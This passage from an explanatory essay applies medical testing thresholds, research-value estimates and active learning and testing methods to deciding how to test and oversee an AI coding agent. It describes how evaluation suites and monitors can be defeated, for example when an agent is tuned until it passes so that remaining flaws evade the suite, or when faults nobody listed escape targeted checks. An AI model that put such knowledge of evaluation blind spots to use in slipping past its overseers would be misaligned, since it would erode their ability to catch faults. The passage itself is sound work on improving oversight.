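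Shortcuts can put the range for testing in the wrong place. Böttcher and Felder discuss a 2013 European guideline on stable coronary artery disease, which recommends non-invasive tests only for patients whose probability of disease is between 15% and 85%. The guideline's reasoning is that these tests are wrong about 15% of the time, so doctors would make fewer mistakes by assuming that a patient below 15% is healthy. This treats a missed case and a needless treatment as equally bad, and it leaves out the cost of testing. An overseer who reasoned this way would run the suite only at probabilities between 11% and 82%, and at 6% would skip a check worth 3.38 points.

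The thresholds also assume that a test gives a yes or no. Many tests give a score, and the best cut-off for calling it positive depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this makes the model recommend too little testing. Suppose one flawed agent in five fails the suite badly, compared with one sound agent in 200. A bad failure could then justify a hold even if the overseer had initially put the chance of a flaw at only 0.3%, so a free suite would be useful even when that chance is well below 1.4%.

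Careless definitions can cause another error. According to *The threshold model revisited*, the classic model does not apply when the definition of a disease includes the outcomes that treatment is meant to prevent, because the analyst then counts those outcomes in both the probabilities and the payoffs. An overseer could make the same mistake by defining a flawed agent as one that will cause serious harm and then discounting the harm again for the chance that it never happens.

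### Choosing and ordering several tests

A doctor using several tests needs to choose their order and a rule for combining the results. The rule might be to treat only if all the tests are positive, if at least one is, or if most are. Böttcher and Felder show that the order doesn't affect the value of the information, but it does affect the cost of testing, because the doctor can stop once the remaining tests can't change the decision. It is therefore better to start with a test that is cheap, harmless and likely to make the others unnecessary.

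The best plan also depends on the probability of disease. In Böttcher and Felder's prostate cancer example, with the benefits and harms of treatment held fixed, if the probability is between 12% and 27%, the doctor should start with the more specific of two blood tests and order the other only after a positive result. From 27% to 44% a single blood test is best, and from 44% to 63% the doctor should use both tests and act if either is positive. For bowel cancer, a $19 stool test is the best choice at low probabilities even though some combinations of tests are more accurate, because the other tests cost hundreds of dollars. They calculated these results from published accuracy and cost figures, without trying the plans on patients. They also assumed that the tests' errors are independent once the patient's condition is known, which may not be true in practice.

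*DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026) describes a framework for ordering laboratory tests that recalculates after each result whether any remaining test is worth its cost. It treats the patient's illness as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of decisions made in stages while the true state stays hidden. In one worked example, a 71-year-old has a 30% probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and antibiotics are worthwhile above about 35%. On a scale where the right decision scores 100, the net value of a procalcitonin blood test is about 12 points, and that of a cheaper, less accurate lactate test is about 3.

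After the procalcitonin result, the lactate test is worth nothing because it cannot move the patient across the threshold. Starting with lactate because it is cheap would also be a mistake. The doctor would still want the procalcitonin result whatever the lactate showed, so this order would save no money.

The quick log review from the last section is in the same position once the overseer has run the test suite. If the suite has raised an alarm, a clean review lowers the chance of a flaw only from 34% to 27%. If the suite has cleared the agent, an alarm from the review raises the chance only from 1.4% to 2.3%. Neither result moves the chance across the 10% threshold, so the overseer should skip the review.

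Higher stakes do not always call for more testing, either. In the sepsis example, raising the harm assigned to a missed case lowers the threshold for treatment, and beyond some point the doctor should give antibiotics at once. But these results are simulated. Allenbrand, who works for the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, chose the payoffs and the lactate test's accuracy for illustration, and says a hospital would need to calibrate the model to its own patients and test it prospectively before using it.

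### Putting a value on research

A research funder faces a similar problem, except that the "test" is a clinical trial and the result guides treatment for thousands of patients. In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (2018), Carlson, Kim and colleagues tried the method with SWOG, a publicly funded network that runs cancer trials in the United States. SWOG's executive committee scores proposals from 1 (best) to 5 and decides which to send to the National Cancer Institute.

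The researchers took nine proposals for randomised trials. For each, they built a small model of the disease and simulated the results the trial might produce. They then compared the health and costs that would follow from treatment decisions made with and without those results, for all the patients likely to face the decision over ten years. Committee members scored each proposal before and after seeing these estimates.

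| Cancer | Estimated value of the trial ($ billion) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown primary | 16.4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Breast | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Bladder | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Pancreatic | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast | −0.03 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast | −0.07 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Stomach | −1.1 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal | −1.1 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal | −2.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

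Eight of the nine scores changed, and Carlson and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in the rankings. Some of the changes in rank were in line with the trials' estimates. The bladder trial rose from joint fifth to joint first, and the stomach trial fell from joint second to seventh.

The evidence that the estimates drove these changes is weak. Seven of the eight changes were for the worse, including two for trials with positive estimates, and the trial with by far the highest estimate stayed at the bottom. The researchers found no association between the estimates and the direction or size of the changes. Their test for paired scores can also detect a general drop in scores that doesn't change their order. No comparison group scored the proposals twice without seeing the estimates, so the reviewers may have become harsher because they were looking a second time. No proposal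 moved between approval and rejection.

The estimates were negative mostly because of drug prices. If a trial succeeds, doctors presumably adopt the new drug, which may cost more than the health it brings is worth. The researchers valued each extra year in full health at $150,000. An ideal decision-maker would decline a drug that cost more than its benefit. This looks like the problem described in the last section, where information does harm because people respond to it in a fixed way.

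Investigators complained that the method penalized them for prices they didn't control, so the team added a second estimate that left out treatment costs. Others objected that it put trials for rare cancers at a disadvantage, so the team added a per-patient estimate. By the end, 42% of the committee members who answered a survey supported making the estimates part of the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed.

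### Why few funders use it

An earlier pilot in the United Kingdom had even less effect. Carlson and colleagues report that its committees found the results interesting and potentially useful, but that the results did not influence their decisions. Some members were unfamiliar with the methods, and some doubted the quality and relevance of the models.

Agencies that must decide whether to pay for a treatment have used the approach more. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information: A Tool to Improve Research Prioritization and Reduce Waste*, write that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on the treatments that the health service in England should offer, had promoted and used it for more than a decade. Similar agencies were adopting it, but bodies that commission research had been much slower to do so. Minelli and Baio saw no real barriers left,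 because free software and faster methods had made the calculations easier.

Five years later, Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) were less optimistic in *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*. They write that few people understand or apply the methods, and that the advanced versions are often impractical in the time available. Those versions require a model of the decision that already describes the uncertainty in all its inputs. An agency like NICE often has such a model because it needs one to judge a treatment, which may explain why the methods have spread further there.

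Woods and colleagues offer a spreadsheet that needs less input. The user enters a range for one uncertain quantity, such as the share of patients who respond to a treatment, and estimates how the programme's benefits and costs change across that range. The spreadsheet calculates the value at which the programme stops being worthwhile, and how much health a study could save if it found that the true figure is on the wrong side of that value. In an invented example, the programme is probably worthwhile already, so a funder should pay no more than about $17,800 for the study.

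They also applied the method to HIV self-testing in Malawi. A study of the programme's costs, finished within a year, would prevent an estimated 67,000 disability-adjusted life years, a measure of health lost to illness and early death. Research on patients' outcomes would prevent about 12,000, and only if the programme went ahead at the same time. Many people would probably have guessed that the outcomes research was worth more.

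These savings come from a model. The SWOG pilot measured reviewers' scores, and neither study measured whether patients were better off because a funder had used the method. In theory, they should be, on average, if the probabilities and payoffs are right and people act on the results. Testing this would require comparing later decisions and patient outcomes between similar funding committees, some with the estimates and some without, which would take many years.

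### Tests that cannot change the treatment

People also ask for tests that they could easily see are useless. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave participants a problem about three invented diseases, each with its own treatment. A patient has an 80% chance of globoma, and otherwise has either popitis or flapemia. A scan is always positive in patients with popitis, always negative in those with flapemia, and equally likely to be positive or negative in those with globoma. Many participants said they would do the scan even if it were expensive.

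Out of 100 such patients, 80 have globoma, and 40 of those test positive. All 10 patients with popitis also test positive, so a patient with a positive result still has a 40 in 50, or 80%, chance of having globoma. The chance is the same after a negative result, so the doctor should treat for globoma either way. Psychologists call the tendency to seek information that can't affect the action "information bias."

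Real doctors order unnecessary tests for many other reasons. In *Why clinicians overtest* (2020), Lam, Pickles and colleagues collected explanations from 65 articles. Fear of lawsuits appeared in 34 of them, pressure from patients in 29, gaps in doctors' knowledge in 25, and discomfort with uncertainty in 24. These counts reflect how often researchers wrote about each reason, which may differ from how much testing it causes. Some of the studies found that lawsuits were not a major influence.

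In one survey in the review, more than half of 1,029 emergency physicians set their testing threshold well below the one calculated from the accuracy of the test and the risk of harm from the disease, because uncertainty made them uncomfortable. This is close to information bias. Ordering a scan to avoid being sued is different. The scan may well be worth it to the doctor even if it is worth nothing to the patient, so teaching that doctor about probabilities would probably not help much.

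Patients can also want a test for reassurance. *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients’ and physicians’ perceptions* analyzes malpractice claims in general practice. Doctors explained that they had not investigated some knee injuries because the result would not have changed the treatment, but the patients had wanted to be reassured and to have anything serious ruled out. An analyst can include reassurance in the payoffs, but should then also include the worry that false alarms cause.

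Doi, do Vale and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of usefulness of laboratory tests ordering by internal medicine residents*, followed 36 doctors in their first year of specialist training at one hospital in São Paulo. At the patient's next visit, the doctors classified what each test they had ordered had been useful for. They saw no use in 17.3% of the tests (313 of 1,807), including 42% of the sodium tests but none of the 53 HIV tests. The researchers suspect that doctors order sodium tests out of habit whenever they order potassium tests.

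Only 100 of the tests, or 5.5%, led a doctor to start, stop or change a treatment. The rest were not necessarily wasted, because a good test can leave the decision unchanged most of the time, as the suite in the release case does. In a fairer audit, doctors would say before each test what result would change the treatment and how likely they thought it was. Some tests that seemed useful in hindsight might fail that audit, such as the 482 that ruled out another diagnosis, if the doctor would have given the same treatment anyway.

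### Information nobody asked for

Doctors also receive information they didn't request, such as risk scores, automatic warnings and the results of tests that someone else ordered. For *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty*, Burns, Shephard and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine general practitioners (GPs) in Cornwall about three invented cases, each designed so that the GP would see little risk until the unrequested information arrived. In one, a woman is short of breath because heavy bleeding has made her anaemic, but a colleague has ordered a blood test for a clot in the lung and the result is positive.

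The new information tended to become the focus of the consultation. Some GPs felt they had to investigate or refer the patient, even when they still believed their first diagnosis. One said that the information "still changes how you feel about the consultation", although it had not changed the likely diagnosis. These GPs worried about how they would justify ignoring a documented warning if the patient turned out to be seriously ill.

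This is one way free information can have negative value. The warning may not change the best treatment, but having it in the record changes what happens to the GP after a mistake. An overseer would face the same pressure if a monitoring tool attached a risk score to every piece of an agent's work and a manager could later ask why nobody had acted on it. Nine interviews can't show how often this happens, and the interviewer already knew four of the GPs, but the mechanism is plausible.

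Other GPs overrode the warnings. One saw them as more pop-ups on an already crowded screen, and others checked the measurements behind a score and found each one unremarkable. Overriding can be the right decision. If a referral is worthwhile only above a 3% risk of cancer, and an accurate alert raises a patient's estimated risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, the GP should override it. A high override rate might mean that doctors are ignoring good advice or that the alerts go off too far below the threshold for action, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

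### What carries over to AI

The testing range is as valid for an AI agent as for a patient, because it depends only on the probabilities and payoffs, but medicine has better figures for these. Böttcher and Felder could look up a German man's chance of developing prostate cancer within ten years, which is 0.4% at age 45 and 6.2% at 65. The overseer has only a sample of fifty agents, three of them flawed, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

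Routine approvals are more like medicine than releases are, because they provide many more cases to learn from. A company that handles thousands of pull requests can count how often each kind of change later turns out to be faulty, much as doctors count cases of a disease by age group. It can also measure how many of those faults a check would have caught. A company that releases a few agents a year has too few cases to do this, so it should rely more on checking whether its conclusions hold over a wide range of probabilities.

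Adaptation is a harder problem. A tumour doesn't change in response to the test used to find it, but developers may keep adjusting an agent until it passes the suite, and the remaining flaws will tend to be ones the suite misses. Suppose this lowers the suite's sensitivity from 80% to 30%. A free suite would then be useful only if the probability of a flaw were between about 4% and 13%, and a suite that cost 2 points would not be worth running at any probability. An overseer who still assumed a sensitivity of 80% would also be too reassured by a clear result, believing the chance of a flaw had fallen to 1.4% when it was really 4.7%.

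Medical research funding has a milder version of this problem, because the people who propose a trial have reasons to be optimistic about it. Carlson and colleagues therefore asked the whole disease committee, not just the team proposing the trial, how uncertain the treatment's benefit was, and showed members how often earlier trials had succeeded. A company could likewise ask people who did not build the agent to estimate the probability of a flaw, and show them its record with earlier agents.

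## Choosing which behaviours to test next

A doctor usually chooses from a short list of tests, but an overseer who decides to test the coding agent may have a great many tasks to choose from. Suppose the company has collected 50,000 tasks of the kind customers set, and its reviewers have time to judge the agent's work on 200.

Which behaviours to test next depends on what the overseer wants to know. To find out where the agent fails, they can use active learning, which selects data points to label so that a model learns more from fewer labels. Here a label is a reviewer's verdict on one task, and the model is a small predictor that estimates from a task's description whether the agent will mishandle it. To find out how often the agent fails, they can use active testing, which selects cases to label so that the agent's performance can be estimated more accurately from fewer labels. Similar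 methods could select single outputs for review or internal features to inspect, though those uses raise other problems.

### How active learning picks a case

In active learning, reviewers label a few tasks, an engineer fits the predictor to their verdicts, and a formula called an acquisition function scores every unlabelled task. The reviewers label the highest-scoring task, the engineer refits the predictor, and they repeat this until the budget runs out.

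Many of these formulas come from Bayesian experimental design, which treats each task as a possible experiment and the verdict as its outcome. The best known is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is the expected information gain about the predictor's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. If *θ* stands for the parameters, *x* for a task, *y* for the verdict and *H* for entropy, then

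$$\text{BALD}(x) = H\big(p(\theta)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\, H\big(p(\theta\mid x,y)\big) = H\big(p(y\mid x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H\big(p(y\mid x,\theta)\big)$$

The first version is the expected fall in uncertainty about the parameters. The second gives the same number but is easier to calculate. It is the uncertainty about the verdict minus the part that would remain if the parameters were known. A task therefore scores highly when the parameter settings that fit the data so far give firm but conflicting predictions about it.

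Suppose half of the plausible settings give the agent a 90% chance of failing a database task and the other half give it a 10% chance. The verdict has 1 bit of uncertainty, and 0.47 bits would remain even if we knew which half was right, so the task scores 0.53. A task that fails at random because of a flaky network is just as uncertain, but every setting gives it a 50% chance of failing, so its result wouldn't help us tell the settings apart and it scores zero.

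### Information about predictions that matter

The overseer could also test the agent on a task in COBOL, an old programming language that none of the company's customers use. Half of the plausible settings predict certain failure and half predict certain success. The task therefore scores a full bit, and an overseer using BALD would test it first, even though the result is irrelevant to anything the agent will do for a customer.

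In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) consider a flexible model that fits a curve to points along a line, where only predictions between 0 and 1 matter. They prove that as the observations are spaced further apart, the information gained about the curve grows without limit, while the information about the stretch between 0 and 1 shrinks to nothing.

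Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. The user first specifies which cases matter, as a distribution over target cases *x*\*. A candidate's score is then the amount its label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label *y*\* of a randomly drawn target case:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x^{*}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\Big(H\big(p(y^{*}\mid x^{*})\big) - H\big(p(y^{*}\mid x^{*},x,y)\big)\Big)$$

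| Task to test next | Uncertainty about the verdict (bits) | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| COBOL | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Database | 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The last figure assumes that success on every customer task depends on the same unknown as success on the database task. If that is true of only a quarter of customer tasks, the figure falls to 0.08, which is still higher than the other two.

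In a simulated problem with a pool of 100,000 unlabelled cases and a limit of 50 labels, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that EPIG did better than random choice and BALD did far worse. BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, because a bigger pool contains more unusual cases. On images of handwritten digits, with a limit of 300 labels, EPIG beat both BALD and random choice in all three versions of the task. Its lead over BALD was largest when the pool held all ten digits but only 1s and 7s mattered. EPIG still did well when they drew the target cases from the unlabelled pool, without using knowledge of which cases mattered. On three other datasets, it sometimes only matched BALD.

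An overseer who collects tasks from every available source will have a messy pool, so these results are a good reason to specify the target tasks before choosing tests. Real customer logs are the obvious source of target tasks.

### Choosing by the loss from the decision

EPIG counts a bit of uncertainty about one customer task as equal to a bit about any other, whatever harm a mistake would do. The next step is to choose the case that most reduces the expected loss from the decision that follows. If *ℓ(a, s)* is the loss from action *a* in state *s*, the overseer picks the test

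$$x^{\text{best}} = \arg\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\Big(\min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big(\ell(a,s)\mid x,y\big)\Big)$$

This is the value of information again, with losses in place of payoffs. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) uses it to choose which cases to label.

The formula is hard to compute because it contains a minimisation inside an average. Huang and his co-authors solve the minimisation by algebra for a broad family of losses, roughly those for which the best action is to report a possibly weighted average. The choice between releasing and holding an agent is outside that family, but it has only two actions, so a computer can evaluate both.

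In one experiment, a model started with 3 labelled points on a curve and acquired 25 more. The researchers measured its ordinary squared error and a weighted error that counts mistakes much more heavily where the curve is high.

| How the points were chosen | Ordinary error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce ordinary error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted error | 1.59 | 72 |

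Each method did best on the error it targeted. A sophisticated method with the wrong objective can do worse than random choice, as the method that targeted weighted error did on ordinary error. The same pattern held on three real datasets for predicting quantities, and targeting the weighted loss also helped in classification tasks where two classes mattered fifty times as much as the rest. All of these losses measure prediction error, and nobody in the experiments had to make a decision.

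Huang and colleagues choose one label at a time without planning ahead, so their method could miss tests that are useful only together, like the two quick log reviews in the release example. Approximate beliefs can also cause problems, because, as *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) points out, an approximation can be good overall but inaccurate in the regions that matter most for the decision. For the release decision, that region is around a 10% chance of a flaw.

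The best choice of tests also depends on whose decision they inform. *Action-BED* (2026) defines the best testing policy as the one that minimises expected future loss, assuming the tester then takes the best action. Iqbal and Rainforth tried such a policy where someone else takes the action. In their simulation, a manufacturer can inspect a batch of goods up to 30 times before a consumer accepts or rejects it. The consumer accepts only if at least 80% sure that the batch is good, and is especially suspicious of four of the batch's sixteen zones.

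The policy built around the manufacturer's own decision stopped before the fifteenth inspection on 73% of batches, because by then the manufacturer was satisfied. The consumer accepted fewer than 1% of the batches. The average loss, which counts wrong decisions and the goods destroyed by testing, was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for inspecting at random until the budget ran out. A policy that accounted for the consumer's rule sent 96% of its first five inspections to the suspect zones and had a loss of 0.27. A testing team that reports to a release committee should therefore ask what evidence would change the committee's decision, and keep testing until it has that evidence or runs out of time.

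### Estimating a failure rate from fewer tests

The simplest way to estimate how often an agent fails is to test it on a random sample of tasks and count the failures. Active testing can give a better estimate by sampling some tasks more often than others and then reweighting the results. Without the reweighting, an overseer who concentrated on difficult tasks would overestimate the failure rate.

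Suppose there are *N* tasks, and each draw picks task *i* with probability *qᵢ*. If the overseer divides each result by *Nqᵢ*, a task with double the usual chance of selection counts half as much. The estimate from *M* draws is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N q_{i_m}}$$

where *ℓ* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. On any draw, task *i* comes up with probability *qᵢ* and contributes *ℓᵢ/(Nqᵢ)*, so its average contribution is *ℓᵢ/N*. Adding these up over all the tasks gives the true failure rate, which means that the estimate is unbiased. The argument needs every task that could fail to have some chance of selection.

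In practice nobody tests the same task twice, so the chances change as the pool shrinks. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use weights that correct for this. If *r* tasks are left just before a test, and the task picked had probability *q* of being next, its result gets the weight

$$v = 1 + \frac{N-M}{r-1}\left(\frac{1}{r\,q} - 1\right)$$

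If every remaining task is equally likely to be next, *q* is 1/*r*, and the weight is exactly 1.

Ideally, researchers would select each task with probability proportional to its expected loss. They don't know that loss before testing, so they estimate it with a surrogate, a model whose predictions stand in for the labels they haven't collected yet.

A simpler approach sorts the tasks into groups and samples at random within each. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides the tests between groups in the way that makes the estimate most precise. The number of tests for group *h* should be proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results:

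$$m_h \propto N_h\,\sigma_h$$

Suppose 90% of the coding agent's tasks are routine and fail 1% of the time, while 10% are risky and fail 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is 2.9%. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 0.0995 for routine tasks and 0.4 for risky ones. Multiplying each by its group's share of tasks gives 0.0896 and 0.04, so the risky tasks should get 0.04/0.1296, or about 31%, of the tests.

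| How 200 tests are divided | Routine | Risky | Standard error of the estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the groups | 180 | 20 | 1.12 |
| Neyman allocation | 138 | 62 | 0.92 |
| Mostly risky | 20 | 180 | 2.02 |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by about a third, so a proportional sample would need 297 tests to match it. The overseer has to weight the two groups' results by their real shares of the work afterwards. Without this weighting, the 200 tests would give a failure rate of about 6.9%. In the last row, concentrating too heavily on risky tasks gives a less precise estimate than proportional sampling, because 20 tests are too few to estimate the failure rate on the other tasks, which make up nine tenths of the work.

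The best way to divide the tests changes if some failures are worse than others. Suppose a failure on a risky task does ten times as much harm and the overseer wants to estimate average harm. The risky group's standard deviation then rises from 0.4 to 4, and its share of the tests rises from 31% to about 82%. The overseer should therefore decide what to estimate before dividing up the tests.

### Results on language models

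Three recent studies tried active testing on large language models, and all three report gains over random sampling.

Berrada and colleagues estimated the performance of Llama 2 models on four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They showed the surrogate a few labelled examples at the start and did not update it afterwards. Across budgets of 1 to 400 labels, the median error of the estimate was 32% lower than with uniform random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model ten times its size, so the surrogate need not use as much compute as the model being tested. They also devised a way to estimate the method's error from a single run, which matters because an overseer will normally do only one. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

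*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that write out their answers. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the method groups questions by how much those answers differ in meaning. It then uses the smaller model's consistency to estimate the standard deviation in each group. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to match the precision of uniform sampling, depending on the benchmark. For GPT-5.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 chosen by uniform sampling.

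In one set of tests, the method's error averaged 83.7% of the error from uniform sampling. The best possible allocation across the same groups would have lowered this only to 82.8%, so further improvement would have to come from better groups.

The biggest average gain comes from *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026), which reports an error about 40% lower than with random sampling. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and three sets of medical and science questions, with budgets from 5% to 50% of each set. The paper compared nine ways of selecting questions, and seven did worse than random on average. The 40% is the result for the best of the nine, chosen using the same data, so an overseer who had to pick a method beforehand should expect a smaller gain. Selecting the questions on which the model's own answers were most uncertain, which is probably what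 most people would try first, gave nearly twice the error of random sampling.

The studies' results on reweighting single cases also conflict. Liu and colleagues adapted the method of Berrada and colleagues to written answers, and it failed to beat uniform sampling on any of their four benchmarks. They attribute the failure to the weights. If the surrogate gives a question a tenth of the usual chance of selection and the tested model gets it wrong, that mistake counts as ten. Sampling by group is steadier because every question in a group has the same weight. For an overseer whose surrogate is untested, sampling by group seems safer.

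### When random choice does as well or better

Active learning has a longer and more mixed record. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study, on only four datasets, in which random sampling beat most active strategies in 89% of the experiments. A later team repeated a large benchmark and found that more than half of the strategies had no significant advantage over random sampling. Three other surveys agreed that strategies based on uncertainty work best, but each recommended a different one. Gonsior and colleagues suspect that these contradictions come from different experimental settings, such as the datasets and the number of labels collected at a time.

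The cause of failure is clearer in *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), which tested eight active learning methods on answering questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did little or no better than random selection. They kept choosing groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as ones that required reading text in the image or knowing what a car badge stands for. Active learning became more efficient as the researchers removed these questions from the pool.

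Wrong labels cause a similar problem. Berrada and colleagues found that active testing with the larger surrogate did badly on film reviews. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% had the wrong label. Active testing worked again once they removed the high-loss reviews. A method that selects surprising cases will also select people's labelling mistakes, so reviewers should recheck a verdict on a heavily weighted task before relying on it.

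*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) lists other conditions under which active selection can match or do worse than random sampling. The model may have too few labels at the start to give useful scores, the labels may come in large batches, or the cases may differ from those the model will face later. All three are likely when a company tests a new agent. The review finds the largest gains from methods that select cases that are both informative and diverse, which avoids batches of near-copies.

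Active selection can also take too much time for what it adds. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied how to choose training data for language models with up to 7 billion parameters. A judge compares pairs of answers, and the model learns from the judge's preferences. Selecting pairs by an uncertainty-based method gave little or no improvement over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They suggest that the model's own answers were already varied enough for a random sample to be informative. Active selection did help when they trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to be harmless. Some runs with randomly chosen pairs badly damaged the model's general ability, and active selection largely prevented this. The study concerns training, so it is only indirect evidence about testing.

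Anyone who uses active selection should therefore first compare it with random selection on past data. If the company has a few thousand old tasks with verdicts, it can hide the verdicts, run both methods many times and see which gets closer to the known answer.

### Faults that nobody listed

A more serious problem is that all these methods search where some model predicts there is something to find. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains that Bayesian decision theory gives an outcome influence in proportion to its probability under the model. If a fault is missing from the overseer's list of possible states, its probability is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the strength of the evidence, so no evidence can raise it. A test that could reveal only this fault has no expected information gain and no expected decision value, so the method will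 never choose it. If another test triggers the fault, the calculation will attribute the failure to one of the listed causes.

A poor surrogate does nearly as much damage. Suppose the agent always fails on 1% of tasks, but the surrogate predicts that these tasks are safe, so they get a tenth of the usual chance of selection. In 200 tests, there is an 82% chance that none of them is selected, compared with 13% under uniform sampling. The estimated failure rate is still right on average, as expected in theory, but it is usually 1 percentage point too low because it misses these tasks. It is sometimes several points too high, because each one selected is weighted to add about 5 points.

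The risk is greatest when the surrogate resembles the agent, since similar models may fail on the same tasks for the same reasons. A method that looks for disagreement between them will then miss those failures. Berrada and colleagues had good results on a harder set of questions with a small surrogate from a different model family, which suggests that using a different family offers partial protection.

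### How much to reserve for random tests

The standard remedy is to reserve part of the budget for tasks chosen uniformly at random. These tasks should come from the work the agent will actually do. Reviewers should read the whole record of each one, because checking only for listed faults is unlikely to reveal unlisted ones.

The chance that *m* random tests reveal a fault that shows up on a share *f* of tasks is

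$$1-(1-f)^m$$

Forty random tests have an 87% chance of revealing a fault that affects 5% of tasks, and a 33% chance of revealing one that affects 1%. Forty clean results are therefore fairly strong evidence against faults that affect more than about 7% of tasks, but weak evidence against rarer ones. If a fault affects one task in 10,000, even running all 200 tests at random has only a 2% chance of revealing it. To find such faults, someone has to think of what might trigger them.

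A reserve of randomly chosen tests can add very little variance. In the routine and risky example, choosing a fifth of the 200 tests at random and dividing the rest by Neyman allocation raises the variance by about 1%, and choosing half at random raises it by about 7%. The increase is larger when the targeting is stronger. If the aim is to estimate average harm, with 82% of tests on risky tasks, a reserve of a fifth raises the variance by about 9% and a reserve of half by about 52%.

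Liu and colleagues' method does something similar. It adds a constant to each group's estimated standard deviation, so that a group whose questions look easy still gets tests. The value that worked best targeted tests quite mildly, since a question in the group that looked most certain was still at least 60% as likely to be selected as any other question.

Sampling at random within groups also serves much of the purpose of a reserve, because it can reveal unlisted faults. The 138 routine tests under Neyman allocation would have a 79% chance of revealing an unlisted fault that affects 1% of all tasks, if it occurs only in routine work. A separate reserve matters most when testers choose individual tasks by score, or when some kinds of task would otherwise get no tests.

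When the overseer is looking for faults, the reserve should grow until one more random test is worth no more than the targeted test it replaces. In the release example, the test suite was worth 3.38 points, or about 0.017 points per test if it consists of 200 tests. Suppose there is also a chance *u* that the agent has a serious unlisted fault, which would do 90 points of harm and which reviewers would recognise if they saw it. After *m* clean random tests, the next one is worth about

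$$90\,u\,f\,(1-f)^m$$

| Chance of a serious unlisted fault | Share of tasks on which it shows | Random tests worth running, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 14 |
| 2% | 5% | 33 |
| 2% | 1% | 7 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 6 |

Few random tests are justified when faults are common, because they show up quickly, or when faults are rare, because even a long search would probably miss them. These assumptions support a reserve of between 3% and 17% of the budget. The figures are probably low, since the last targeted tests usually add less than the average targeted test. If those last tests are worth half the average, the figure in the second row rises from 33 to 47.

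The chance of an unlisted fault is hard to estimate, but a company can at least count how many of its past incidents were of a kind that nobody had listed before release. If most of them were, a reserve of 3% is too small.

### When a better estimate is worth nothing

The three active-testing studies measured the error of an estimate, but not whether the estimate improved anyone's decisions. A more precise estimate of a failure rate has no decision value if every plausible rate would lead to the same action.

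Suppose the company would release the coding agent at any failure rate below 8%. After 200 tests, the estimate is 2.9%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 5%. The overseer should release the agent at either end of that range, so cutting the variance by another third would not change the decision. If a customer's contract sets the limit at 3%, the same reduction could be very valuable.

Before spending time on a more precise estimate of a failure rate, an overseer should work out what rate would change their decision. If that rate is well outside the plausible range, the remaining hours are better spent reading randomly chosen tasks in full, because a fault no one has listed could still change the decision.

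## Deciding when to call on a human reviewer

Once the company has released the coding agent, customers choose its tasks, and the agent keeps reaching steps that it could take on its own or ask somebody about first. Like any other check, asking a person has a net value, but its main downside is that it takes time from someone who was busy with something else and may have other agents waiting.

### The cost of interrupting

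An agent should ask a human reviewer when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the harm of interrupting them. Suppose the coding agent is about to delete some old configuration files. There is a 4% chance that the customer doesn't want this, and an unwanted deletion would do 50 points of harm. The agent would otherwise go ahead, so a reliable answer prevents that harm 4% of the time and is worth 2 points on average. If interrupting a reviewer does 1 point of harm, the agent should ask.

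Now suppose that other agents are waiting for the same reviewer, and that this question would delay them at a cost of 1.5 points. Asking then costs 2.5 points for an answer worth 2, so the agent should go ahead. If *p* is the chance that the step is unwanted, *L* the loss, *c* the cost of the interruption itself and *d* the cost of the delay to others, the agent should ask when

$$pL > c + d$$

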